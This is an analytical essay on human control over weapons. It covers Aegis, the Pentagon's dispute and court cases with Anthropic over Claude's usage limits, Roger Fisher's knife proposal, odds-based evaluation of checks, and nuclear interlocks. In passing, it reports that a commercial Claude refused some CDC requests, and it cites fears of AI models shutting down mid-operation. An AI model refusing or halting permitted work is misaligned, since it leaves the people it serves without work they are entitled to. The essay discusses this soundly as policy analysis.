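Aegis, a ship defense system from the 1970s, is the best example of a weapon that an approval rule would ruin. It can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Davidovic explains that its commander picks "doctrines", which match each kind of expected threat with one of four levels of autonomy, instead of making every decision separately. Aegis might fire by itself at one kind of threat but wait for approval before firing at another.

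The curve of the earth hides a missile flying a few meters above the waves until it is about 27 kilometers from the ship. At two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in a little over half a minute. If eight such missiles arrive together and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 40 seconds, when the missiles have hit. The interceptors also need time to fly. An attacker who knew about the approval rule would send more missiles at once. The officer could approve shots at the whole group with one button, but would then be approving a category of target, much as the commander did when choosing the doctrine.

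Davidovic, a philosopher who also works with the US Naval Academy, argues that most people who want a human in the loop want one for safety. If a weapon works better without a human, she concludes, safety is no longer a reason to require one. She also accepts that if a person makes the system safer, the person should be there. On this view the dispute is factual, and the facts about missile defense are fairly clear.

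They are much less clear for weapons that hunt people. Aegis fires from a known ship at fast, distinctive objects that usually have nobody aboard, and its crew is watching. Even under those conditions, automatic defenses have killed people by mistake. A drone that looks for fighters in a town has none of these advantages, and armies rarely publish the error rates that would show whether it makes fewer mistakes without a human in the loop. The analogy between Aegis and such a drone is at least as loose as the nuclear one.

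### What the rule costs a leader

A less flattering explanation for the nuclear rule is that it protects the president's own power. A president who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give away the greatest power of the office, and so would one who let a general decide. The president gives up little by insisting on a human decision, because the president is the human who decides. A president can therefore support the rule without having any view on whether a machine could make the decision.

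A human-control rule for all weapons would not give a leader any such power. Junior officers would approve each strike, and the military would lose drones and miss targets as a result. If leaders support human control mainly where it protects their own position, their nuclear promises are poor evidence that they would, or should, accept it where it has military drawbacks.

In Seoul in 2024, governments asked for stronger human control over nuclear weapons than over military AI in general, which fits this account but fits equally well with a sincere belief that nuclear weapons are different. A better test is whether leaders keep the nuclear rule even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and to some extent they do. A machine that retaliated automatically would stop an enemy from preventing retaliation by killing the president first, yet American leaders have chosen for decades to do without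 one. Presumably they also fear that the machine could make a mistake that kills them along with everyone else.

This fear is missing from ordinary war. When a drone picks the wrong target, the dead are usually far from the leader who sent it, and often foreigners. So the argument from interest weakens the precedent that treaty supporters cite, but it also helps their case. Leaders have good reasons of their own to be careful with nuclear weapons and fewer to be careful with drones, and outside rules matter most where self-interest does not restrain leaders.

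### Anthropic and the missile question

People in this debate usually cite nuclear weapons as the reason to keep humans in control, but in December 2025 a Pentagon official argued for relaxing that control because of a possible missile attack on the United States.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. Anthropic, an AI company, had supplied its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

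At a meeting on December 4, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract had allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the hypothetical weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile and quoted a defense official's paraphrase of Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work it out.

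Michael has given more than one account of the exchange. In a March 24 court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception. On a podcast earlier that month, he recalled asking about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond. He said on the podcast that the company offered an exception for the missile and then another for a drone swarm, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He objected to this case-by-case approach because he could not predict what the military might need over the next 20 years.

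Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether Amodei asked for a phone call. But the podcast's account is close to Anthropic's. In both, the company was willing to allow missile defense, and the Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier's list of exceptions.

The call would also have mattered less than it does in the story. In her district court order, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model already running on military systems. The Pentagon could have used Claude first and argued about the contract afterward. It could still have worried that the model itself would refuse, since a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

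Anthropic's main reason for the weapons limit was that it did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Anthropic's position is narrower than the nuclear analogy, because a better model could change it.

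The Pentagon's main reason was authority. Hegseth told the company on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. An official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and wanted only permission for all lawful purposes. Michael was less reassuring on the podcast, saying he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy "because someday it'll be real".

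Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress had created to guard against sabotage, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

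Judge Lin disagreed, ruling on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and stretched a law about covert sabotage to cover an open disagreement over contract terms. She found the measures "illegal and baseless" but stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. She also pointed out that the government had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a danger.

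On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on government supply-chain security, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found it reasonable to exclude a supplier that had refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation.

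The exclusion under the 2018 act therefore stands for now, while Judge Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings are about how the government may treat a supplier, not whether software may choose whom to attack.

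### Testing the hypothetical

Michael's question is effective because almost everyone answers that the machine should shoot down the missile. That answer is consistent with a rule that people must approve attacks on people, because a missile has no crew. The ICRC's proposed limits and the Pentagon's directive both allow supervised defenses against missiles, though the directive's exemption for local defense may not cover a system with weapons in space to protect the whole country, like Trump's planned Golden Dome. SecurityWeek reported that Michael called an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space and would only hit "something that's trying to get you".

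His reason is good, but it does not apply to most other uses of autonomous weapons. A false alarm that triggers an interceptor usually just wastes the interceptor, while one that triggers a nuclear launch could kill millions. Both decisions may have to be made within minutes of the same warning, yet the Pentagon wants to let a machine fire the interceptor and promises that a person will decide on a nuclear launch. The difference is how much harm firing by mistake would do, so anyone considering autonomous weapons that target people instead of missiles should also consider that harm. Michael's other example, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, passes this test fairly easily, but a drone swarm that attacks infantry does not.

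It is also unclear what a general-purpose language model would add in those 90 seconds, since Aegis has tracked and engaged missiles for decades without one.

The hypothetical counts against an absolute rule, because anyone who says that no weapon should ever fire without human approval has to accept losing the ship or the city, and few people do. It also partly supports Michael's complaint about exceptions, since a list written in 2025 will miss situations that arise in 2035. The usual solution is to define the exception by its features, such as a target without people aboard and too little time to ask for approval, as the Pentagon did in its directive.

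### Many copies of the same mistake

The comparison table counts harm per error, which understates the risk of autonomous weapons. A nuclear launch is one decision with an enormous effect. If ten thousand drones run the same flawed software, their decisions are closer to one decision repeated ten thousand times than to ten thousand small, separate ones.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a bus for a military truck. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about ten, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose the drones share a flaw that appears only in certain light, which occurs in one battle out of a hundred. Nothing goes wrong in the other 99 battles, but in that one all 1,000 drones attack buses. The average is still ten mistakes per battle, but the worst case is a massacre that might well start a larger war. Testing can easily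 miss such a flaw because the drones work perfectly in any other light.

The government made a version of this argument in court. Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In May, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The lawyers wanted to show that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but the government also conceded to Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If nobody can inspect these models well enough to rule out a hidden fault, that is a reason for caution about putting any supplier's model in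 thousands of weapons.

Defenders of the exception can answer that people share mistakes too. A hundred officers who read the same wrong intelligence report will approve the same wrong targets, so a person behind every drone protects against a common error only if that person has some other source of information. Engineers who find a flaw in shared software can correct it in every copy, whereas each new group of soldiers has to learn the lesson again. An army can also limit the damage from a shared error by releasing weapons in small groups, checking the results before sending more, and not running the whole fleet on one model.

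These answers work best when the attacks are spread out over time. They do little for a mass attack that ends before anyone has looked at the first result, and large numbers of cheap drones make such attacks possible. The case for treating nuclear launch as an exception looks weakest here, because the decision to release the drones is, like a launch, rare, large and irreversible. Even then, human approval of every shot is not the obvious remedy, because a president who orders a nuclear strike makes one decision that covers many aim points. The closest equivalent for drones would be a senior officer who has to decide, with current information, whether to release the swarm at all.

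## Fisher's proposal and the objection that a check must test the decision itself

Requiring a person's approval can prevent wrongful attacks in two ways. The person may recognize that an attack is wrong, or may be so reluctant to kill that they approve few attacks of any kind. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation expert, proposed a check on nuclear launch that would almost certainly make presidents reluctant. It is much less clear that the check would help them tell a justified launch from an unjustified one, and the same doubt applies to an approval button on an autonomous weapon.

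### The code beside the heart

Fisher published the idea in the March 1981 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that a young officer accompanies the president with a case containing the launch codes. Fisher suggested instead implanting the code in a small capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a big butcher knife, and a president who wanted to fire nuclear weapons would first have to kill the volunteer "with his own hands". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, quotes the passage at length in *The Heart of Deterrence* (2012).

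Fisher worried that a president could order a nuclear attack while feeling distant from the deaths it would cause. He pictured a president at a staff meeting approving "SIOP Plan One" (SIOP was the American nuclear war plan) as if it were an abstract question. He thought such jargon kept the deaths out of sight. With the knife in hand, the president would have to say, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die", and then see "what an innocent death is".

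Fisher's friends in the Pentagon thought the idea was terrible. They told him that having to kill someone "would distort the President's judgment", and he might never push the button. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, record another reaction: "My god, that would be the taking of an innocent life!"

It is hard to know how serious Fisher was. He began the passage with "My favorite activity is inventing", which Wellerstein leaves out but which appears in a mailing-list post by Farber (2017), *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981*. Task & Purpose's *Should Presidents Be Required To Physically Murder An Aide* compares the proposal to Jonathan Swift's satirical advice that the Irish eat their babies. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* (2017) concludes that Fisher never expected a volunteer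 to have the operation, but adds that the psychiatrist John Mack cited the idea in 1985 as a rare moral deterrent that might work. Even if the proposal was satire, it rests on a claim about how leaders think that is supported by good evidence.

### How far away the deaths are

People care a great deal about one life in danger, but each additional life adds less to their concern. Psychologists call this psychic numbing. Slovic and Lin give the example that a threat to 88 people feels about the same as a threat to 87.

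They also give an example from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war planning at the time. The expected death toll of the US nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, it rose because planners assumed that the Air Force would replace its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, not because anyone had newly judged that the country needed to kill so many more people.

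*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports newer evidence from survey experiments with 2,957 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, and chose between fighting on and ending the war with a nuclear strike on a city. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 31.6 percent chose it. The other group read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, and 27.6 percent still chose it.

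American deaths affected support far more. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American losses and 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. So respondents reacted to a relevant reason, the lives of their own soldiers, but gave little weight to the number of foreigners killed. This result is close to what Fisher feared, although the respondents were answering an online survey with nothing at stake, and a president with advisers might do better.

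It fits his remedy less well. George is an American officer, so killing him would make an American death vivid, which the respondents already took seriously, and not an Iranian one. A president who thinks a strike will save 20,000 soldiers might see George as one more soldier sacrificed to save the others. George also dies whether the strike would kill a thousand people or a hundred million, so killing him may teach a president what one death is, but it can't convey the difference between a limited strike and the destruction of a country.

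### What the knife tests

Fisher's friends in the Pentagon had a better argument than he allowed, though perhaps not quite the one they intended. Stabbing a person you know takes a strong stomach or a weak conscience, whereas judging a launch means working out whether the reported attack is real, who is behind it, what a strike would achieve, how many people it would kill and whether anything less would be enough. A surgeon or a former commando might find the stabbing easier than a schoolteacher would, without being any better at judging whether to launch.

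Fisher's check can therefore keep the code from a squeamish president who has an excellent reason to launch, and let a callous president get it without a good reason.

Fisher's proposal might also change who becomes president. Task & Purpose ends by asking whether it is "an invitation to elect presidents" who have an appetite for butchery instead of scruples. An anonymous commenter on Boing Boing's *Proposal* predicted more directly that only "tough guys willing to cut out someone's heart" could win an election. An anonymous comment isn't evidence about voters, but the reasoning is sound. If everybody knows about the knife, a candidate who admits to being unable to use it has more or less announced that the country will not retaliate, and an opponent will surely point this out to voters.

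The survey suggests that such a change in leaders could matter a lot. It scored respondents on eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million made far less difference.

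### The odds that a launch is justified

A check is merits-tied if justified attacks pass it more often than unjustified ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a check accomplishes:

odds that a passed launch is justified = prior odds × P(pass | justified) / P(pass | unjustified)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone applies the check, that a launch is justified. P(pass | justified) is the chance that a justified launch passes the check, and P(pass | unjustified) is the chance that an unjustified one does. If the two chances are equal, the fraction is one, and passing the check doesn't change the odds that the launch is justified.

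Suppose that over many presidencies, presidents consider 1,000 launches, of which 100 would be justified. The table shows how several checks would handle these decisions. Its last column adds the unjustified launches each check would allow to the justified launches it would block.

| Check | Justified launches that pass (of 100) | Unjustified launches that pass (of 900) | Share of passed launches that are justified | Errors of both kinds |
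|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 |
| Passes 20% of both kinds | 20 | 180 | 10% | 260 |
| Passes 90% of justified, 5% of unjustified | 90 | 45 | 67% | 55 |
| Passes 10% of justified, 30% of unjustified | 10 | 270 | Under 4% | 360 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | None pass | 100 |

If one president in five could kill George, whatever the reason for the launch, and the rest could not, Fisher's proposal would allow 20 percent of justified launches and 20 percent of unjustified ones. There would be fewer launches, but the same proportion would be justified.

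If voters then began to favor tough candidates, so that three presidents in five could do it, 60 justified and 540 unjustified launches would pass. Ten percent of the launches would still be justified, but there would be three times as many unjustified ones.

The check that passes 10 percent of justified launches and 30 percent of unjustified ones could arise by accident, though no one would design it that way. Presidents who can stab an aide may also be the ones who think of launching for bad reasons. If they account for 270 of the 900 unjustified launches but only 10 of the 100 justified ones, and nobody else can use the knife, the check will have exactly these pass rates.

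### What can be said for Fisher

Even the lottery stops 720 wrongful launches, though it also blocks 80 justified ones. It is therefore better than no check unless blocking a justified launch is more than nine times as bad as allowing a wrongful one. Since submarines could still retaliate later, hesitating could hardly be nine times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

This defense would also justify never launching. Blocking every launch would stop 900 wrongful launches and 100 justified ones, which is the same nine-to-one ratio. If the two kinds of error count equally, never launching is better than the lottery, because it produces 100 errors instead of 260. On this reasoning, the knife is an indirect way of preventing nuclear launches, and it lets a fifth of them through.

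Fisher might not have minded the merits objection. Galchen (2025), in *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*, quotes him as writing in the same essay that exploding nuclear weapons would bring neither victory, nor power, nor peace. Anyone who believes that no launch could ever be justified can ignore both the objection and the odds formula, because there would be no justified launches to let through. Only the number of launches the knife would stop would matter to them.

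A better defense is that the deaths are themselves part of the merits. A president who approves "Plan One" without any sense of the people it would kill has left out the greatest harm. Slovic and Lin argue that leaders under threat tend to think this way, concentrating on security and hardly considering foreign deaths, rather than weighing those deaths and deciding to accept them. If having to use the knife makes a president consider them, it corrects a distortion in his judgment rather than causing one, as Fisher's Pentagon friends thought it would.

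The president would also have to look at George and give him a reason, which is easier when there is one. The knife may therefore be somewhat more likely to stop an unjustified launch than a justified one. Suppose it were applied to 100 justified launches and 900 unjustified ones. If it let through 40 percent of the justified launches and 5 percent of the unjustified ones, 40 and 45 would go ahead, so almost half of those would be justified. Nobody knows the real rates, and no experiment could ethically measure them.

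But most of what is valuable in this defense doesn't need the knife, because a president can know what a launch would do to people without being able to cut someone open. Slovic and Lin suggest assigning a senior adviser to force evidence about the human consequences into the discussion. They also want presidents to practice in person. In 1983 the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in a war game called Proud Prophet, which used real war plans and ended in a global nuclear war. The Reagan administration's nuclear rhetoric became noticeably milder afterward, though that alone doesn't show the game caused the change.

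Rose McDermott, a political scientist whom Galchen interviewed, proposes a checklist like the ones hospitals use to make sure surgeons operate on the correct knee. One of her questions is "What is your confidence that this incoming attack is real?" A president should be less confident during a false alarm than during a real attack, so this question, unlike the knife, tests the merits of the decision. Another is "What are your values?", which seems less useful because a callous president could answer it fluently.

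### Credibility, and Chamberlain's hostages

According to Task & Purpose, many commentators think Fisher's rule would be terrible for the credibility of American deterrence. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon presumably had this in mind when they said the president might never push the button. They were defending the "always" half of Feaver's always/never dilemma.

The objection exposes a weakness in the table, which treats the 1,000 contemplated launches as fixed. An enemy who believes the president could not kill George may be more willing to attack. There would then be more cases in which a launch was justified, and the knife would block most of those too. The table also doesn't count the harm from the additional attacks themselves.

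How much this matters depends on the threat. A one in five chance of losing every major city should be enough to deter almost any government. It would deter less if the threat was already doubtful, such as a promise to use nuclear weapons to defend a distant ally. A country that worried about its credibility could also restore it by electing someone who would clearly kill George without hesitation, so voters who wanted a credible deterrent would have a reason to choose leaders whom the check fails to stop.

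Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, proposed a different way to make leaders feel the consequences of nuclear war. He described it in a mid-1980s letter to the president of the Federation of American Scientists, which Wellerstein found in Chamberlain's papers. The 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a family member, such as a child, grandchild, or perhaps a niece or nephew, to live in the other country. These relatives would get excellent schooling. Chamberlain disliked the word "hostages" and admitted that the plan was a gimmick.

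Wellerstein reads the letter as proposing a remedy for moral hazard, the problem of people taking risks when others bear the losses. A leader with a bunker under a mountain risks other people's lives more than his own. Wellerstein points out that ordinary citizens are already hostages to nuclear war. Chamberlain would have put the leaders' families in the same position.

Having a leader's grandchild live in the enemy's capital has some advantages over the knife as a check. Nobody has to do anything gruesome, so it doesn't favor leaders who can tolerate gore. It would restrain some callous leaders, because a man who could stab an aide may still love his granddaughter. The danger to her also depends on the target, since a strike on Moscow would kill her if she were at school there, while one on a remote air base might not. Above all, the leader has a strong motive to find out whether an alarm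 is real.

That last effect would tie Chamberlain's check to the merits of the decision, but only indirectly. A justified retaliation would endanger the child just as much as a response to a false alarm. A leader who is certain that the attack is real might therefore still hold back, and the enemy would know it. Chamberlain's plan would at least weaken both sides' threats equally if both complied, but it would also give each government a means of blackmail in much smaller disputes.

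### The tracking condition

The demand that a check respond to the merits of a decision closely resembles an idea in the philosophy of autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define "meaningful human control", starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, people control what they do, in the sense that makes them responsible for it, only if the process behind their action can recognize strong reasons and respond to them.

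One of their examples is an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help. He agrees that he ought to go out, and going out would be safe, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. His own mind causes what he does, but it doesn't respond to the reasons he accepts. A president who is convinced that a launch is justified but cannot bring himself to stab George is in much the same position.

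Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines together. Their tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a method for telling whether children are present at a target tracks the truth when it would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't.

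A check tracks the merits, in this sense, if a justified attack would pass it and an unjustified one would not. The two pass rates in the odds formula measure how close a real check comes to this. No check will track the merits perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems as long as they are reliable enough for their purpose.

The philosophical version does add to the formula, because a good pass rate can be an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but someone noticed that it was relying on the background, since most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. An officer can make the same kind of mistake. One who approves every target with a rifle will have a perfect record in a district where every man with a rifle is a fighter, but will approve strikes on farmers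 in a district where farmers carry rifles. A test that covered only the first district would miss the problem.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when her data feed shows civilians walking past it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. Her belief is true, and she has good grounds for it because the feed has always been reliable, but she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. An approving officer who sees only what the software supplies is in her position every time, and may often be right, but only because the software is right.

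Tracking is weaker than the merits test in one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for that reason, in a deliberate unlawful attack. The weapon is tracking the commander's bad reasons. A check tied to the merits would have to stop that attack, so it needs a standard of justification that doesn't depend on what the person in charge wants.

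For nuclear launches such a standard is hard to find. People disagree about whether any launch could be justified, and there are no cases since 1945 to learn from. A standard is easier to find for conventional strikes. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and investigators can often establish afterward who was in a building that was hit. Whether a check tests the decision itself is therefore a more practical question for drone strikes than for nuclear launches.

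### The test applied to an approval button

Fisher's knife is hard to use for reasons that have little to do with whether the attack is right. An approval button has the opposite fault, since it makes any attack easy to approve, right or wrong. Either check may let through right and wrong attacks at nearly the same rate.

The mix of proposals is also different, since most of the targets a competent army proposes are probably legitimate. For example, 900 of 1,000 proposed targets might be justified and 100 unjustified.

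| Check | Justified attacks that pass (of 900) | Unjustified attacks that pass (of 100) | Share of passed attacks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex: passes 98% of both kinds | 882 | 98 | 90% |
| Ordeal: passes 20% of both kinds | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Fair review: passes 80% of justified, 50% of unjustified | 720 | 50 | 94% |
| Good review: passes 95% of justified, 10% of unjustified | 855 | 10 | 99% |

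The ordeal applies Fisher's idea to drones by imposing a requirement so unpleasant that officers usually can't go through with it. It stops 80 wrongful strikes but also 720 justified ones. For nuclear launches, the same pass rates stopped 720 wrongful launches and 80 justified ones. With drones, the ordeal does more good than harm only if a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. Mere reluctance, a reasonable safeguard when nearly every proposal is a mistake, is therefore a poor one when nearly every proposal is sound.

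A milder version of Fisher's idea is common. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a decision to kill requires the combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice, which a machine can't do. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, reports this view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and argues against critiques of its kind. As a safeguard against error, the requirement has the same weakness as Fisher's proposal, because an officer can suffer terribly over both justified and unjustified attacks and still approve them. Its defenders may answer that the suffering is meant as something a killer owes the person killed, not as a way to catch errors. The odds formula doesn't address that argument. Compassion might also help an officer notice reasons that a machine would miss, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

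To make the officer's approval a review rather than a reflex, an army has to change what that approval depends on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list ways a person can be in the loop without being in control: too little information, too few options, no capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances, or no real idea of what the system can do. Each suggests a remedy. The officer could have information the software doesn't use, such as a call to a unit that can see the building. The screen could hide the software's verdict until the officer has recorded what the target appears to be and how recently anyone looked for civilians. The officer also needs enough time, and commanders who don't punish refusals.

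An army can test whether such measures work by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong with sound ones during exercises, and counting how many of each kind the officers approve. If they approve 98 percent of both, the button is not a safeguard, even if the regulations call it one. The exercises would have to vary the setting and include fake data to catch officers who have learned to look for the snow. The formula can't be used to predict how real operators perform, which has to be learned from the evidence on automated systems.

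The formula also applies when software does the checking. Software that compares each target with a list of hospitals is merits-tied, since it blocks attacks on hospitals and leaves most others alone. This is a problem for anyone who defends a human requirement purely as a way to prevent mistakes. Suppose software achieves the pass rates of the good review, and the army then adds an officer who performs like the fair review and whose errors are independent of the software's. Of the 865 attacks that get past the software, the officer stops 5 of the 10 wrongful ones and 171 of the 855 justified ones. The officer still improves the odds that an attack is justified, but is worth having only if a wrongful strike is more than 34 times as bad as a missed target. Without the software, the threshold was 3.6 times. As software gets better at screening targets, a person has to perform better to be worth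 adding for accuracy alone.

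## Locks, codes and second signatures: nuclear safeguards that could be borrowed

A president's decision is only one of several conditions for an American nuclear explosion. Someone must also enter a code that unlocks the weapon, two officers must act together, the weapon must receive a special arming signal, and its sensors must detect a real flight. Some people who study military AI think that autonomous weapons should have similar safeguards, and that requiring a human to approve each attack copies only a small part of what makes nuclear weapons safe.

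Locks and sensors can help prevent failures that an approval button does little about, such as a hacker sending a drone false orders or a warhead going off when a truck crashes. They work equally well at any hour, and most take only a fraction of a second, so they avoid the delay that makes armies resist human approval. But each one tests only the condition its designers chose, and none tests whether the attack is justified.

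### What each safeguard tests

An interlock is a device or rule that blocks an action until a set condition is met. The best-known nuclear interlock is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Missile crews receive the code only with the launch order.

The United States developed these locks after placing nuclear weapons in allied countries, where little prevented a host government or an American general from using them. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The military had long resisted them, partly because a lock might fail after a real order to fire and partly because locks reduced commanders' independence. Some of that resistance may have continued after the order. A former launch officer has said that the Air Force, worried that the codes might not be available in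 a war, set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, but that doesn't quite rule out his account.

Crews use a sealed authenticator to check the launch order rather than the weapon. Minuteman crews keep one in a two-lock safe that neither officer can open alone. When an order arrives, they compare its code with the sealed one. If the codes match, the crews assume the president sent the order. But Blair points out that the Pentagon command center and its backups hold all the codes in the message, so a match shows only that the order came from a command center. A submarine crew that received an order with no earlier rise in alert level would surface to confirm it.

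The two-person rule requires two qualified people to act together, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. In a missile control center, the key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must agree that the order is valid, but they are not asked whether it is wise.

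Two other interlocks guard mainly against accidents. The first lets a weapon arm only when it receives a specific signal from an external generator, which shows that someone meant to arm it. The signal's pattern is so distinctive that electrical noise is very unlikely to reproduce it. The second uses sensors to check that the weapon has gone through the forces of a real flight in the right order. For a missile warhead, these are the hard push of launch, a period of free fall, and deceleration on re-entering the atmosphere, none of which a warhead would experience in a burning storage building.

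| Safeguard | What it tests | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Authority: whether the user has a code from higher command | A thief, or a general acting alone |
| Sealed authenticator | Authority: whether the order came from a command center | A forged order |
| Two-person rule | Agreement: whether two trained people accept the order as valid | One rogue or confused officer |
| Intent signal | Intent: whether someone deliberately armed the weapon | Stray electricity |
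| Flight sensors | Physical circumstances: whether the weapon is really in flight | A fire, a fall or a crash |

Suppose a president believes a false alarm and orders retaliation. The codes are genuine, both officers agree that the order is valid, the signal shows intent, and the missile flies as it should. Every interlock works, but the launch is still a mistake. In the odds formula, justified and unjustified presidential orders pass the interlocks at the same rate.

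Interlocks do block some unjustified launches. A launch caused by a thief or a short circuit is clearly unjustified, and interlocks block those far more often than they block real orders. Across everything that might set off a weapon, they are therefore more likely to block an unjustified launch than a justified one. This is not true among launches that a president orders, where whether an interlock blocks a launch is unrelated to whether the launch is justified.

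### Major Hering's question

The gap has been publicly known for about half a century, largely because of Harold Hering, a missile officer and decorated Vietnam rescue helicopter pilot. In late 1973, as President Richard Nixon was deep in the Watergate scandal, Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force told him that he had no need to know whether an order was lawful, and he replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He had been expecting a promotion, but the Air Force discharged him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership".

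General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the keys. Hering denied this in 2017. He said he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience if nobody had told him how the system checked a president's decision.

The Air Force had a reasonable argument against letting crews judge whether to launch. An officer underground has no satellite data or intelligence reports, so his decision to refuse would have little to do with whether the launch was justified. If enough officers made private judgments, an enemy might also start to doubt that the missiles would fly. But by his own account, Hering assumed that some check on the president existed and wanted to know what it was, not to have a veto himself. The Air Force could have told him without giving crews any power to judge, though there was apparently little to tell.

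### One signature or several

The best argument for a check on the president's authority to order a nuclear attack comes from Nixon. In 1974 he told reporters that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to route any emergency order from the president through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter note in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (2018) that Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Nixon had ordered an attack.

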